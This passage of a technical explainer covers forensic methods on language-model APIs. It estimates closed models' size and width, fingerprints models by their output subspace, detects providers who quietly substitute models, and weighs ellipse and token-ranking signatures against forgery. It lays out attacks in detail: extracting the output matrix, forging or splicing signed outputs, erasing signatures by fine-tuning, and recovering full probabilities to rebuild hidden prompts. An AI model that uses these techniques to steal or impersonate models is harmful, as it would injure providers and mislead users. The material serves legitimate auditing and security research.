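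The estimates are rough. Li puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The first version of Li's paper put it at 8.8 trillion. Two researchers then reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although Li's paper said it didn't, and that about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and replied that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. Li later revised the scoring and removed 89 questions.

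Even after the revision, a model that refuses to answer still looks the same as one that does not know. Claude Opus appears to shrink from about 1.3 trillion weights in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes this to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models.

Nikolić's test also relies on memory, but it has the model predict the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Larger models have memorized more of these texts. Nikolić estimated the size of each of 19 dense models from a curve fitted to the other 18, and every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For mixtures of experts, Nikolić claims only a lower bound. The bound held for all 16 open-weight models tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the real size. Nikolić's bound for GPT-4.1 is 111 billion weights and Li's estimate is 2.2 trillion. Both can be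 correct because the first is only a minimum, but together they give a competitor very little information about the model's size.

### What the width adds

gpt-3.5-turbo shows most clearly what knowing a model's width can contribute, because people have estimated its size in so many ways. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* reported 20 billion weights, a figure from a Microsoft paper that was withdrawn within days. Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) describes a later Microsoft paper that listed ChatGPT at about 175 billion and noted that its sizes were estimates from public articles. In Li's test, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 62.2% of the questions correctly, which implies about 245 billion weights, since Li's calibration assigns 236 billion to a score of 61.9%.

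| Source | Basis | Weights (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | guessed width of 4,096 | about 7, active only |
| *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* | width, assuming a mixture of experts | 3 to 4 times the active weights |
| Nikolić | memory of famous texts | 17, and at least 9 |
| The Decoder | withdrawn Microsoft paper | 20 |
| Kellogg | later Microsoft paper, citing public articles | about 175 |
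| Li | memory of obscure facts | about 245 (own scale, calculated from the score) |

These figures do not all refer to the same version of the model, and the results of the two memory tests differ by a factor of 14. The tests' design may explain part of that gap. Nikolić's test requires a model to reply with exactly one word, which an older chat model may do badly. Li's does not penalize wrong guesses, which favours a model that always attempts an answer.

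Even an imprecise width narrows this range. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, has a width of 12,288. Finlayson and colleagues found no more than about 4,650 dimensions, and errors in their data could only have made that number too high, so the gpt-3.5-turbo of early 2024 was almost certainly not a retrained version of that model. It also could not have been any other dense model of similar size, because with a width of 4,608 it would have needed nearly 700 layers to reach 175 billion weights and more than 950 to reach 245 billion. If either of the high estimates is right, the model must have been a mixture of experts that left a large majority of its weights unused for any given token. The low estimates fit a mixture of experts with 7 to 9 billion active weights and about 20 billion in total, or possibly a dense model with 9 billion.

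The width is therefore most useful alongside an estimate of total weights. It gives a rough estimate of the active weights that does not depend on the provider's prices, so a competitor can use it to estimate the provider's margin without assuming one first. Comparing active with total weights also indicates how sparse the model is, which developers of closed models rarely disclose. But only d itself is measured exactly. The estimate of active weights derived from it can be wrong by a factor of three, as the Kimi models show, which is no better than estimates from price or memory tests. Measuring the width also requires more access than a memory test, which uses factual questions and works on any model that returns text.

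## Identifying a model by the subspace of its outputs

DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 all have a width of 7,168, so an outsider who knows only the width cannot tell which of them is running behind an API. The output subspace can distinguish them, because it depends on the numbers in W as well as on its shape. Models trained separately end up with different numbers, so their subspaces have practically no outputs in common.

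This follows from counting dimensions. In three-dimensional space, two different planes through the same point always share a line, but in four dimensions they usually share only that point. In general, two randomly placed d-dimensional subspaces of a v-dimensional space meet only at the origin if v is at least 2d. For LLaMA 7B, 2d is 8,192 and v is 32,000. At the origin all logits are equal, so every token is equally probable, and no useful model produces that output.

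Trained matrices are not random, but Yang and Wu (2024) argue in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* that differences in starting weights, training data, settings and hardware rule out two models sharing an output subspace by chance.

### Measuring the remainder

To test whether a logit vector ℓ came from a certain model, take d independent outputs of that model as the columns of a matrix L and look for multiples x that reproduce ℓ. If the model produced ℓ, then Lx = ℓ has a solution. Otherwise, the method of least squares finds the combination that comes closest, and the length of what is left over measures how far ℓ lies from the subspace:

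remainder = ‖ℓ − Lx‖

In the four-token example above, (3, −1, 2, 4) leaves no remainder. For (3, −1, 2, 5), the closest output the model could produce is (3.33, −1.33, 2, 4.67). The remainder has a length of 0.58, so the model did not produce this vector. With a real model, rounding leaves a small remainder even for the model's own outputs, so the tester has to choose a cutoff.

The tester does not need to know the prompt, since the model's outputs for all prompts lie in the same subspace, and needs only one output vector. Most other ways of identifying a model lack one or both of these advantages. A watermark, which a provider adds by skewing the model's choice of words, can be detected only over many tokens, as Finlayson and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper. Some developers train a model to give a telltale answer to a secret prompt, but then the tester has to be able to send that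 prompt. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the subspace among the "intrinsic" fingerprints, which arise without the developer adding them.

As with measuring the width, though, the test needs the logits of more than d tokens, so a top-20 list is not enough.

### Neighbouring checkpoints of one model

In their 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues tried the test on Pythia-70M, whose developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved at many points during training. They took one output from the checkpoint at training step 120,000 and computed its remainder against the subspaces of various checkpoints. The output fit only the checkpoint that had produced it. The checkpoints immediately before and after left large remainders, and so did those of similar models.

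The dimension count does not cover neighbouring checkpoints, which are nearly identical, so their subspaces are not randomly placed. The experiment used only one output from a very small model, but it indicates that even a little further training tilts the subspace enough to detect.

### What a change reveals about an update

Because the subspace depends only on W, a customer who saved a model's outputs last month could compare them with today's and learn which part of the model the provider has changed. Finlayson and colleagues listed the possible cases, and the table adds the evidence for each.

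| Logits for the same prompt | Subspace | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update | By definition |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or a fine-tune that leaves W alone | Yang and Wu demonstrated the fine-tune; the hidden prompt follows from the mathematics |
| Different | Old one plus a few dimensions | LoRA update that includes W | Finlayson and colleagues proposed it; Yang and Wu demonstrated it |
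| Different | New | Full fine-tune, or another model | Pythia checkpoints; two versions of Gemma |

A hidden prompt is text that the provider puts before the customer's text. Changing this prompt alters the hidden state h but not W, so the new logits stay in the same subspace. Fine-tuning only the inner layers also leaves W unchanged, so someone who checks only the subspace cannot tell which of the two changes the provider made.

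LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way of fine-tuning. It leaves the original matrix as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, A with r columns and B with r rows, where r might be 16. If the developer applies it to W, the logits become

(W + AB)h = Wh + A(Bh)

Wh lies in the old subspace, and A(Bh) is a combination of the r columns of A, so all the new outputs lie in the old subspace enlarged by at most r dimensions. A full fine-tune can add as many as d dimensions.

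Finlayson and colleagues left detecting this pattern to future work. Four months later, Yang and Wu published a simple method that counts how many dimensions a suspect model's outputs add to the original subspace. They tested it on Google's Gemma, which has a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 256,000. They fine-tuned either the attention layers or the last layer on two datasets, using LoRA with ranks of 16, 32 and 64, and collected 300 outputs from each version. For comparison, they used a later version of Gemma with the same architecture, which they call Gemma-2.

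| Model tested against Gemma's W | Average remainder | Added dimensions (at most 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 0.00008 | 1 |
| Gemma, LoRA on attention layers | 0.00007 to 0.00011 | 1 |
| Gemma, LoRA on last layer | 670,000 to 760,000 | 11 to 22 |
| Gemma-2 | 550,000 | 300 |

(The large remainders are probably squared distances, because for a plain distance of that size the typical logit would have to be above 1,000. The single added dimension in the first two rows comes from working with probabilities instead of logits.)

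When LoRA was applied to the last layer of a copy of Gemma, the remainder was even larger than for Gemma-2, so a test using the remainder alone would have missed the copy. The dimension count still identified it. When Yang and Wu collected 3,000 outputs from Gemma-2, the count rose to 2,052, about the model's full width, so its subspace has practically nothing in common with Gemma's. However, the count doesn't reliably indicate the rank of a LoRA update. The rank-64 updates added only 11 dimensions on one dataset and 22 on the other.

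### Tracing a copied model

An owner who suspects that another company is selling a stolen copy of its model already has the output matrix W, and needs only full probabilities from the suspect's API to check whether the outputs lie in the same subspace. Yang and Wu got almost the same results when they used a logit bias to rebuild those probabilities from responses that listed only the top five tokens. The test can also detect commercial use of an open-weight model whose licence forbids it. A seller can add a hidden prompt that tells the model to call itself something else, but this doesn't change the subspace.

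A failed match is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Finlayson and colleagues call the test one-sided because a dishonest seller can escape detection by slightly fine-tuning the whole model. Finlayson (2026) adds in a university lecture, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, that fine-tuning can erase such a signature while preserving the model's abilities. Counting dimensions helps only against low-rank updates, and Yang and Wu did not test it on full fine-tunes of different strengths. Even a match is not conclusive if the seller had a reason to imitate someone else's subspace, which is easy once that subspace is known.

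The lecture's example of a disputed identity is Reflection 70B, which its developer announced in September 2024 as the world's top open-source model. Three days later, an X user alleged that the model's API was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an added prompt, and that a filter was deleting the word "claude" from its answers. Neither the prompt nor the filter would have affected the subspace test, but the test would have required full probabilities from the disputed API and Claude's subspace for comparison. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed providers and found that Anthropic's API returned no logprobs, so probably only Anthropic could have supplied Claude's subspace.

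### What a rival could learn

A rival could use the same comparison to find out which products share a base model. If a company's general assistant and its more expensive legal assistant have the same output subspace, the legal one is almost certainly the general model with a different prompt or newly trained inner layers.

Another target is the fine-tuning services that let customers train a private version of a closed model on their own data. Several providers offer these without explaining which weights the training changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infer details of such a service from whether and how the last layer changes, but they did not test this. Going by the update table, an unchanged subspace would mean that the service does not change W, and a few added dimensions would point to LoRA. A competitor could learn something from this about how the provider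 keeps the service cheap, but hardly enough to copy it.

### When the API returns only a few probabilities

Customers are less able than owners to identify a model by its subspace. They worry that a provider might save money by quietly serving a smaller model, or a quantized one, whose weights take up fewer bits. Cai and colleagues describe the subspace as a unique signature that would reveal such substitutions, but dismiss the test as impractical because no well-known provider gives full logprobs. Of the 11 providers they surveyed in March 2025, seven returned any logprobs, and none returned more than 20 per token. That is enough for a customer to check whether the logits have changed, but too few to check whether the subspace has.

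Even a change in the logits is hard to establish. When Cai and colleagues ran the same model on two types of Nvidia chip and with different software, the logprobs differed slightly each time. They still consider comparison with a trusted copy the strongest software-only method, though not accurate enough, and customers of closed models can't use it because they have no copy. Text is a much weaker signal when the substitution is subtle. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized version, and the classifiers were right between 49% and 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

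In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compare an API's outputs with its earlier outputs, so they don't need a trusted copy of the model. They send the letter "x" several times, each time requesting one token of output and recording the top logprobs. They then average each token's logprob and test whether the averages have changed by more than the usual noise. They evaluated the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. They score it by the probability that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one, so chance is 0.5.

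| Method | Score | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing samples of text | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error of the top two scores overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra test is the lower price. Logprobs were also far more sensitive to small changes, revealing as little as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA updates, which alter the weights much less.

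The same group then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model sold by a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to discuss the details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, but about 80% of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models. None of these changes is necessarily a substitution, because new chips or software can also shift the logprobs, and the method cannot distinguish between these causes. Checking the subspace could help, because it would not change if the provider had only moved the model to other hardware.

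Logprob tracking also has limited reach. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned logprobs on request.

### Auditing from text alone

For the remaining endpoints, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At the lowest randomness setting, the API alternates between the two answers. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the API then gives only one answer. In tests on open models, this method scored 0.9 on the same scale at a cost of $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, it detected changes on 8 of 53 live endpoints. One coincided with a substitution that the provider Together AI had disclosed in its public changelog, where requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model were redirected to a different one with 14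 billion.

Comparing an API's current outputs with its past ones cannot expose a provider that has been substituting another model since the first day. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this case that works if the advertised model is open-weight. The auditor collects ordinary answers from the API and uses a genuine copy of the model to calculate each answer's probability. Honest providers use different randomness settings and hidden prompts, which shift the probabilities of all the answers together. The auditor corrects for this by choosing the one setting that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still highly improbable.

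The researchers audited 26 endpoints that they classed as honest and raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. They also simulated a provider that secretly answers 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, the audit caught the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It did worst when Qwen3.6-27B, served from the developer's own platform with default settings, replaced its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. The audit never caught this substitution at 10% of requests and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%. When another company served the same older model, the audit caught the 10% substitution 69% of the time, so detection depends on how the provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is.

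Stronger evidence requires the provider's help. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses verifiable computation, techniques for proving that a computer carried out a specified calculation. The method detects a different model in more than 40% of audited requests and a quantized version in at least 1.3%, with an estimated false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. If the provider makes the substitution on every request and each check is independent, six audited requests are enough to catch a different model with 95% probability, while catching a quantized version could take about 230.

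## Whether a thief can fake a model's signature

Anyone who has collected d independent outputs from a model can produce new ones in the same subspace, so a match with that subspace doesn't prove that an output came from the model. The four-token toy model returned (2, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 4, −2). Their sum, (3, 4, 7, −1), passes the linear test even though the model never returned it. A forger can also take an output from another model and move it to the closest point in the stolen subspace. A reseller could use this to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, and a customer could use it to claim that a provider's model gave an answer it never gave.

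In the April 2026 lecture, Finlayson said it was still an open problem whether an unforgeable signature exists. Finlayson and colleagues had already described a signature that is expensive to forge, based on the exact surface on which a model's outputs lie. In June 2026 they described another, based on the order of the tokens, and proved that forging it is computationally hard.

### From a sphere to an ellipse

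The learned scale factors and W stretch the sphere that normalization produces into an ellipsoid (an ellipse in two dimensions). A model's logits therefore always lie on this one surface within the output subspace.

Suppose the toy model normalizes its hidden states to a length of √2. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) then give the logits (1, 1, 2, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 2). If x is the logit of token 1 and y that of token 3, every output satisfies

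2x² − 2xy + y² = 2

which is the equation of an ellipse. The average of the two outputs, (1, 0, 1, 1), lies in the subspace and passes the linear test, but the left side of the equation comes to 1 instead of 2.

In Finlayson and colleagues' test, a verifier undoes the last layer by centering the logprobs, reversing the multiplication by W, and removing the offsets and scale factors. The verifier then measures how far the length of the result is from the radius of the sphere. For the averaged output, the recovered hidden state is (1, 0), whose length is 1 instead of 1.41. Like the linear test, this test needs a single complete output and no prompt, but the verifier must know W, the scale factors and the offsets.

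Researchers tried the test on outputs from Olmo 2 7B, a slightly earlier checkpoint of Olmo 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. To make the test harder, they first forged the linear signature by moving each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces while changing the probabilities of shared tokens as little as possible. The model that had produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude, and the test could tell the two Olmo checkpoints apart.

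Some common API settings leave the signature intact. Temperature, which divides all the logits by the same number, shrinks or enlarges the ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the signature is still recognizable, because all genuine outputs then miss the original ellipse by the same amount. Quantization should not matter either, because providers generally leave the output matrix at its original precision. But if the API returns fewer than d logprobs, the verifier can sometimes rule a model out but cannot confirm that the output came from it.

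### What it costs to find the ellipse

A thief who has only the subspace can choose any direction in it, but does not know how far along that direction the ellipse lies. The known way to find out is to collect genuine outputs and fit an ellipse to them. Five points determine an ellipse in a plane, but d dimensions require d(d + 3)/2, because the equation has that many unknown coefficients and each point supplies one equation. For a width of 4,096, that is 8,394,752 outputs, about 2,000 times as many as W requires.

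A good fit to far fewer points would mean little. According to *Randomstrasse101* (2025), a collection of open mathematical problems, simulations suggest that some ellipsoid centered on the origin passes through any batch of fewer than about d²/4 random points. A thief with too few outputs would therefore find an ellipse that fits them all but is still wrong.

If the API reveals only a few logprobs per request, the number of requests grows with the cube of the width, d. Once the thief knows the subspace, d logits are enough to fill in the rest of an output, but the thief needs roughly d²/2 outputs, or about d³/2 logits in total. The prompts also have to be slightly longer, because there are too few one-token prompts to produce that many different outputs. Finlayson and colleagues calculated the cost at OpenAI's prices of 16 September 2025.

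| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The last figure is hypothetical because it assumes that a model of this size costs as much to query as gpt-4-turbo. The figure for gpt-3.5-turbo uses the upper limit on its width. At a width of 4,096, the cost would be about $103,000. Finding the ellipse of babbage-002 costs nearly 90 times as much as the $12 that Carlini and colleagues estimated for its W, but a determined individual could still afford it. A large company could afford to find the ellipse of gpt-3.5-turbo.

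The thief then has to solve about d²/2 equations with as many unknowns. Standard methods take time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns, so the computing time grows with d⁶. Doubling the width d makes the computation take 64 times as long. *Robust Ellipsoid Fitting Using Axial Distance and Combination* (2023), which is not about language models, reports the same growth rate. Finlayson and colleagues timed a fitting program on 64 processors for widths from 8 to 256 and extrapolated to 4 years for babbage-002, 254 years for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 16,167 years for Llama 3 70B.

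The figure for babbage-002 is probably too high because it seems to be based on a width of 2,048, which is the width of the older babbage. Each of the three times is about 64 times the one before, which fits widths of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. For babbage-002's width of 1,536, the same curve gives less than nine months.

Finlayson and colleagues warn that their extrapolations are only meant to give an intuition. Going from a width of 256 to 8,192 multiplies the computing time by a billion, and the results are for one program on a modest machine. For a width of 4,096, solving the equations by ordinary elimination takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second could do that in minutes if it had room for some 560 terabytes of coefficients. The answer might not be usable, because errors in the collected logits can make simple methods return a surface that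 is not an ellipse, as happened with some small models. Still, an estimate of hundreds of years on 64 processors does not mean the computation is out of reach for a government or a large company.

So far, researchers have fitted the ellipses of only very small models. Carlini and colleagues, who devised the method, demonstrated it on Pythia-14M and noted that it often runs much faster than sixth-power scaling would imply. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with a million weights and a width of 64, with slight errors caused by the constant ε in the normalization. Khilar recovered W almost perfectly, apart from an unknown rotation, on a toy model of the same width. A forger doesn't need to know the rotation, because rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged.

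Finlayson and colleagues call the signature "forgery-resistant" instead of unforgeable because they cannot rule out a way of producing new points on the ellipse without fitting it first. They tried several shortcuts, but approximate methods were too inaccurate and larger models needed too much memory for graphics chips. A verifier that answers unlimited yes-or-no questions could provide another shortcut. In a model without offsets, each direction in the subspace meets the ellipse at only one distance from the origin, so a thief can pick a direction and try different distances until an output passes.

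### The ellipse as a secret key

Checking an output against a known ellipse is quick, but finding an unknown ellipse is slow and expensive. Finlayson and colleagues therefore propose using the ellipse like a message authentication code, a standard cryptographic tool. Normally, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender calculates a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check that the tags match. In the proposed version, the ellipse is the key, and the list of logprobs is both the message and the tag, because the fact that it lies on the ellipse shows that it is genuine.

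As an example, they imagine a law that requires providers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sues over a harmful answer and the provider denies having produced it, the third party can check the logprobs the user received. The provider would not have to hand over the whole model or its hidden prompt. But the user must have received and saved nearly complete logprobs, not just text. Everyone also has to trust the third party, because anyone who holds the ellipse can forge outputs as well as check them.

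The test also authenticates each token separately, which allows a splicing attack. To fake the answer "The bridge is safe", a forger needs one genuine list of logprobs with "The" ranked first, another with "bridge" ranked first, and so on. The lists can come from unrelated prompts, and each still passes the test.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest two defences. The provider could give the verifier a database of every output it has produced, though this might be too expensive. Or the verifier could use prompt inversion, which reconstructs the preceding text from a list of logprobs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* describes a method up to three times as accurate as earlier ones. If the text reconstructed from the later lists does not fit the beginning of the answer, somebody has probably tampered with the answer. This evidence is only statistical,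 and much weaker than the guarantee a cryptographic code normally gives.

A customer could also ask the model to repeat a harmful sentence and then submit the logprobs without the prompt. These outputs would pass the ellipse test because the model produced them. The dispute would then depend on the prompt, which the test does not check.

Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a provider that wanted to authenticate its answers would do better to attach an ordinary cryptographic code to each one. But every model with a final normalization layer already has an ellipse, so the provider could use it without changing how it runs the model. It would still have to give the ellipse to the verifier.

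### Which orders of tokens a model can produce

The ranking signature requires only the order of the tokens from most to least probable, not their probabilities. A ranking is feasible for a model if some hidden state h produces it. The toy model's four tokens have 24 possible rankings, but only eight are feasible. Token 1's logit is always the average of token 3's and token 4's, so token 1 ranks between them and can never come first.

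In larger models the feasible share is far smaller. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 400, Finlayson and colleagues calculate that about 10²⁶⁰⁸ of roughly 10¹³⁰²⁷¹ possible rankings are feasible. They prove that the share shrinks faster than exponentially as the width grows, provided the vocabulary is at least twice the width. A ranking from one random matrix is therefore almost certainly infeasible for another.

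A verifier who has W can check a ranking with a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear inequalities at once. The unknowns are the d entries of h, and each inequality requires one token's logit to be higher than the next one's. To get the order 1, 2, 3, 4 from the toy model with h = (a, b), the logits would have to satisfy

a > b > a + b > a − b

The middle inequality requires a to be negative and the last requires b to be positive, but then a cannot be greater than b, so no hidden state produces this order. For a top-k list, the program puts the first k tokens in order and requires all the others to rank below them.

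Trained matrices are not random, so Finlayson and colleagues tested rankings on related models. They took 100 rankings from a late checkpoint of Pythia-70M, which has a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. For each ranking, they looked for the smallest k at which another model could not produce the top-k list. For an untrained model, k was below 100. For the final checkpoint of the same training run, and for a sister model trained on slightly different data, k was in the hundreds but below 512.

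The full rankings were feasible only for the checkpoint that produced them. One more training step changed no weight by more than 0.000122, but it made all 100 rankings infeasible. Many of the 50,304 logits are nearly tied, so a tiny change to W reverses some pairs, and adjusting the 512 entries of h can't put all of them back in order.

The test also works on larger models, though slowly. A ranking from Olmo 3 8B became infeasible for the model's fine-tuned Instruct version at k = 2,481. Each linear program took two to three minutes, and the whole search about half an hour.

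Finlayson and colleagues suggest using the signature to check alleged leaks. If someone publishes what they claim are a closed model's weights, anyone with a few long rankings from the API can test whether the published W could have produced those rankings. A match would mean the leaker had the real weights, but a mismatch would be less conclusive because the provider may have updated the model after the leak.

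### Why matching the rankings is hard

Finlayson and colleagues define forging this signature as finding a matrix with the same feasible rankings as the secret W. They use a geometric problem about points in a plane to prove that this is hard even if the thief has the complete set of rankings.

In a model of width two, each token's row of W is a point in the plane, and a ranking is the order of the points along the direction of h. Turning h through half a circle changes the order step by step. For the toy model's first three tokens, the orders are 312, 321, 231 and 213. Each step swaps two neighbours, every pair swaps exactly once, and the last order is the reverse of the first. Mathematicians call any list of orders with these properties a simple allowable sequence.

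Such a sequence is easy to write down, but there may be no points that produce it. This happens even for some sequences with only five points, contrary to a conjecture Perrin made in 1882, which *A universality theorem for allowable sequences with applications* (2018) recounts. The same paper proves that deciding whether suitable points exist is complete for a class of problems called ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, confirms the result for simple sequences.

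The problems in ∃ℝ are equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The complete problems are the hardest in the class and at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Forging rankings is at least as hard as the geometric problem, because a fast method for forging would also solve that problem. One could give the method the orders in a sequence, together with their reversals, and ask for a matrix of width two. The rows of any matrix it found would be the points, and if it found none, no such points would exist.

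This result is stronger than the one for the ellipse, whose fitting time grows only as a power of the width. But it concerns the worst case, and a code is secure only if nearly every key is hard to find. Finlayson and colleagues note that the average difficulty of ∃ℝ problems is unknown. *Smoothing the gap between NP and ∃ℝ* (Erickson, van der Hoog and Miltzow, 2019) shows that many such problems differ from NP problems only on contrived inputs whose solutions need an enormous number of digits. A real output matrix can't be such a solution, since the developer stores each weight in a few bytes. The problem may still be as hard as those in NP, but the extra difficulty of ∃ℝ probably does not protect real models.

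Finlayson and colleagues also tried to forge a small random matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns. They used gradient descent to adjust a second matrix, trying to make it produce a sample of the first one's rankings. Three of five attempts succeeded with a sample of 48 rankings, but attempts with more than 50 generally failed. None of the three successful copies could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original. This shows that one obvious method fails, but a thief could try others.

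The proof also applies only to a thief who sees nothing but rankings. A thief with sufficiently precise logits could avoid the hard problem by computing the output subspace directly, since that subspace determines which rankings are feasible. The copies of W that Carlini and colleagues took from ada and babbage were probably not precise enough for this. The typical error in those copies was 0.0005 or more, several times the largest change in the training step that made all of Pythia's full rankings infeasible.

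A forger may need only one convincing ranking, not the whole set. Finlayson and colleagues leave open how hard it is to forge a single output, for both the ellipse and rankings. Near-copies of a genuine ranking are easy to make. The hidden states that produce a given ranking fill a cone with at least d sides, and crossing a side normally swaps one pair of neighbouring tokens. At least d of the v − 1 possible swaps therefore lead to another feasible ranking, so swapping a random pair of neighbours in a Pythia-70M ranking works at least 1% of the time. But a forger gains little from swapping two neighbours far down the list. It remains open whether someone without W can produce a feasible ranking with a different message.

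### What long rankings give away

Full rankings also allow a thief to steal an approximate copy of W. Finlayson and colleagues replace each logit with the token's position in the ranking and apply the same SVD as before. This works because tokens whose logits rise and fall together also move up and down the ranking together. If the hidden states follow a normal distribution, a simple formula converts the correlation between two tokens' ranks, ρₛ, into the correlation between their logits:

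ρ = 2 sin(πρₛ/6)

The table of correlations for every pair of tokens has rank d. If every token's logit varies by the same amount across prompts, the table spans the same subspace as W. With enough rankings, a thief could then recover that subspace exactly.

Real models only partly meet these conditions. In Pythia-70M, the logits of most tokens vary by similar amounts, but the hidden states are only roughly normally distributed. The recovered matrix still came fairly close to the real one and improved with more rankings. However, it was much too inaccurate to forge the signature, since its top-k lists stopped matching at a k of about 360 to 390. Even for simulated hidden states that met the conditions, the error fell so slowly that getting it near zero would apparently take an exponential number of rankings, if it is possible at all.

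If customers can ban chosen tokens, they can recover the full ranking even when the provider doesn't return it. Banning the most probable token reveals the second, banning both reveals the third, and so on. Removing logprobs from an API is therefore not enough to hide W completely.

A shorter list can reveal the signature without giving away much of W. For Pythia-70M, Finlayson and colleagues put the suitable list length, k, between about 370 and 16,000. At k = 370, half of the top-k lists were infeasible for the sister model. When k was below about 16,000, the matrix they recovered was less similar to the real W than the sister model's matrix was.

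Both limits depend on the provider's goal. At k = 370, one list has an even chance of ruling out the sister model, but if the lists were independent, ten would all fail to rule it out about once in a thousand tries. The upper limit is a matter of degree, because a thief with shorter lists still gets a rough copy of W. Finlayson and colleagues suggest setting k equal to the width as a cautious choice. This reveals the width, but for both Pythia-70M and Olmo 3 8B the recovered matrix was less accurate than the comparison model. For Olmo, that setting means returning 4,096 ranked tokens for every token of text, far more than any API in Cai and colleagues' survey returned.

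### Removing a signature instead of faking it

Like the subspace test, both signatures fail if the seller of a stolen model retrains it slightly. Any change to W alters both the feasible rankings and the ellipse, and changing the scale factors or the offsets also alters the ellipse, so a single step of training the whole model is enough to break both signatures.

This sensitivity also causes problems for honest providers. To check an old output, a verifier needs the last layer of the exact version that produced it, so the provider would have to archive that layer after every update. The small numerical differences between chips described above can also swap nearly tied tokens. This might make a genuine full ranking fail the test, though a shorter list contains fewer near-ties. Finlayson and colleagues tested rankings only on open models, so it is not yet clear how often a commercial API's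 own outputs would fail.

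## Reading full probabilities, hidden prompts and token statistics

Once an outsider knows the output subspace, further complete answers become much cheaper, because about d scores from each one determine all the others.

### Completing an answer from part of it

In the four-token example above, two known answers and the first two logits of a third (3 and −1) were enough to determine its last two (2 and 4). This calculation uses the subspace but not W, and any two independent answers would work. If the API returns logprobs instead of logits, the outsider needs one more entry as a reference.

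For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with v = 100,000 and d = 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that getting all the next-token probabilities takes 800 API calls with the subspace and 25,000 without it. The 25,000 figure assumes four new logprobs per call, while the 800 figure would require five. At four per call, the lower figure becomes about 1,000, which is still a 24-fold reduction. The reduction factor is v/d, so it is largest for models with a small d and a large vocabulary. It is nearly 100-fold for Pythia-70M and would be 70-fold for gpt-oss-120b.

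The same saving applies if the API returns no logprobs and the outsider has to infer each token's score from the bias needed to make the model choose that token. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that getting every token's score this way would take 800,000 queries, or eight per token. That looks too low, because a search that halves the range each time needs about 27 queries per token to reach the precision they assumed. Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries per token for a lower precision. At that rate, getting every score would take 370,000 queries, or about 15,000 using the subspace.

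The choice of tokens matters when the scores are imprecise. If the toy model's second row were (1, 0.01) instead of (0, 1), the first two logits would be almost equal for every prompt. The outsider would have to recover the second number in the hidden state by dividing their tiny difference by 0.01, which would multiply any error in that difference by 100. Choosing somewhat more than d tokens at random makes such amplification much less likely.

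Finlayson and colleagues note that one person could collect the subspace and share it with any number of others, who would pay only the lower price. The subspace stays valid until the provider changes W. They also mention a harmless use: the subspace is needed for a method of choosing tokens that avoids certain sampling errors. But full probabilities are mainly useful for training an imitation of the model and for reconstructing a prompt that the provider wants to hide.

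### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

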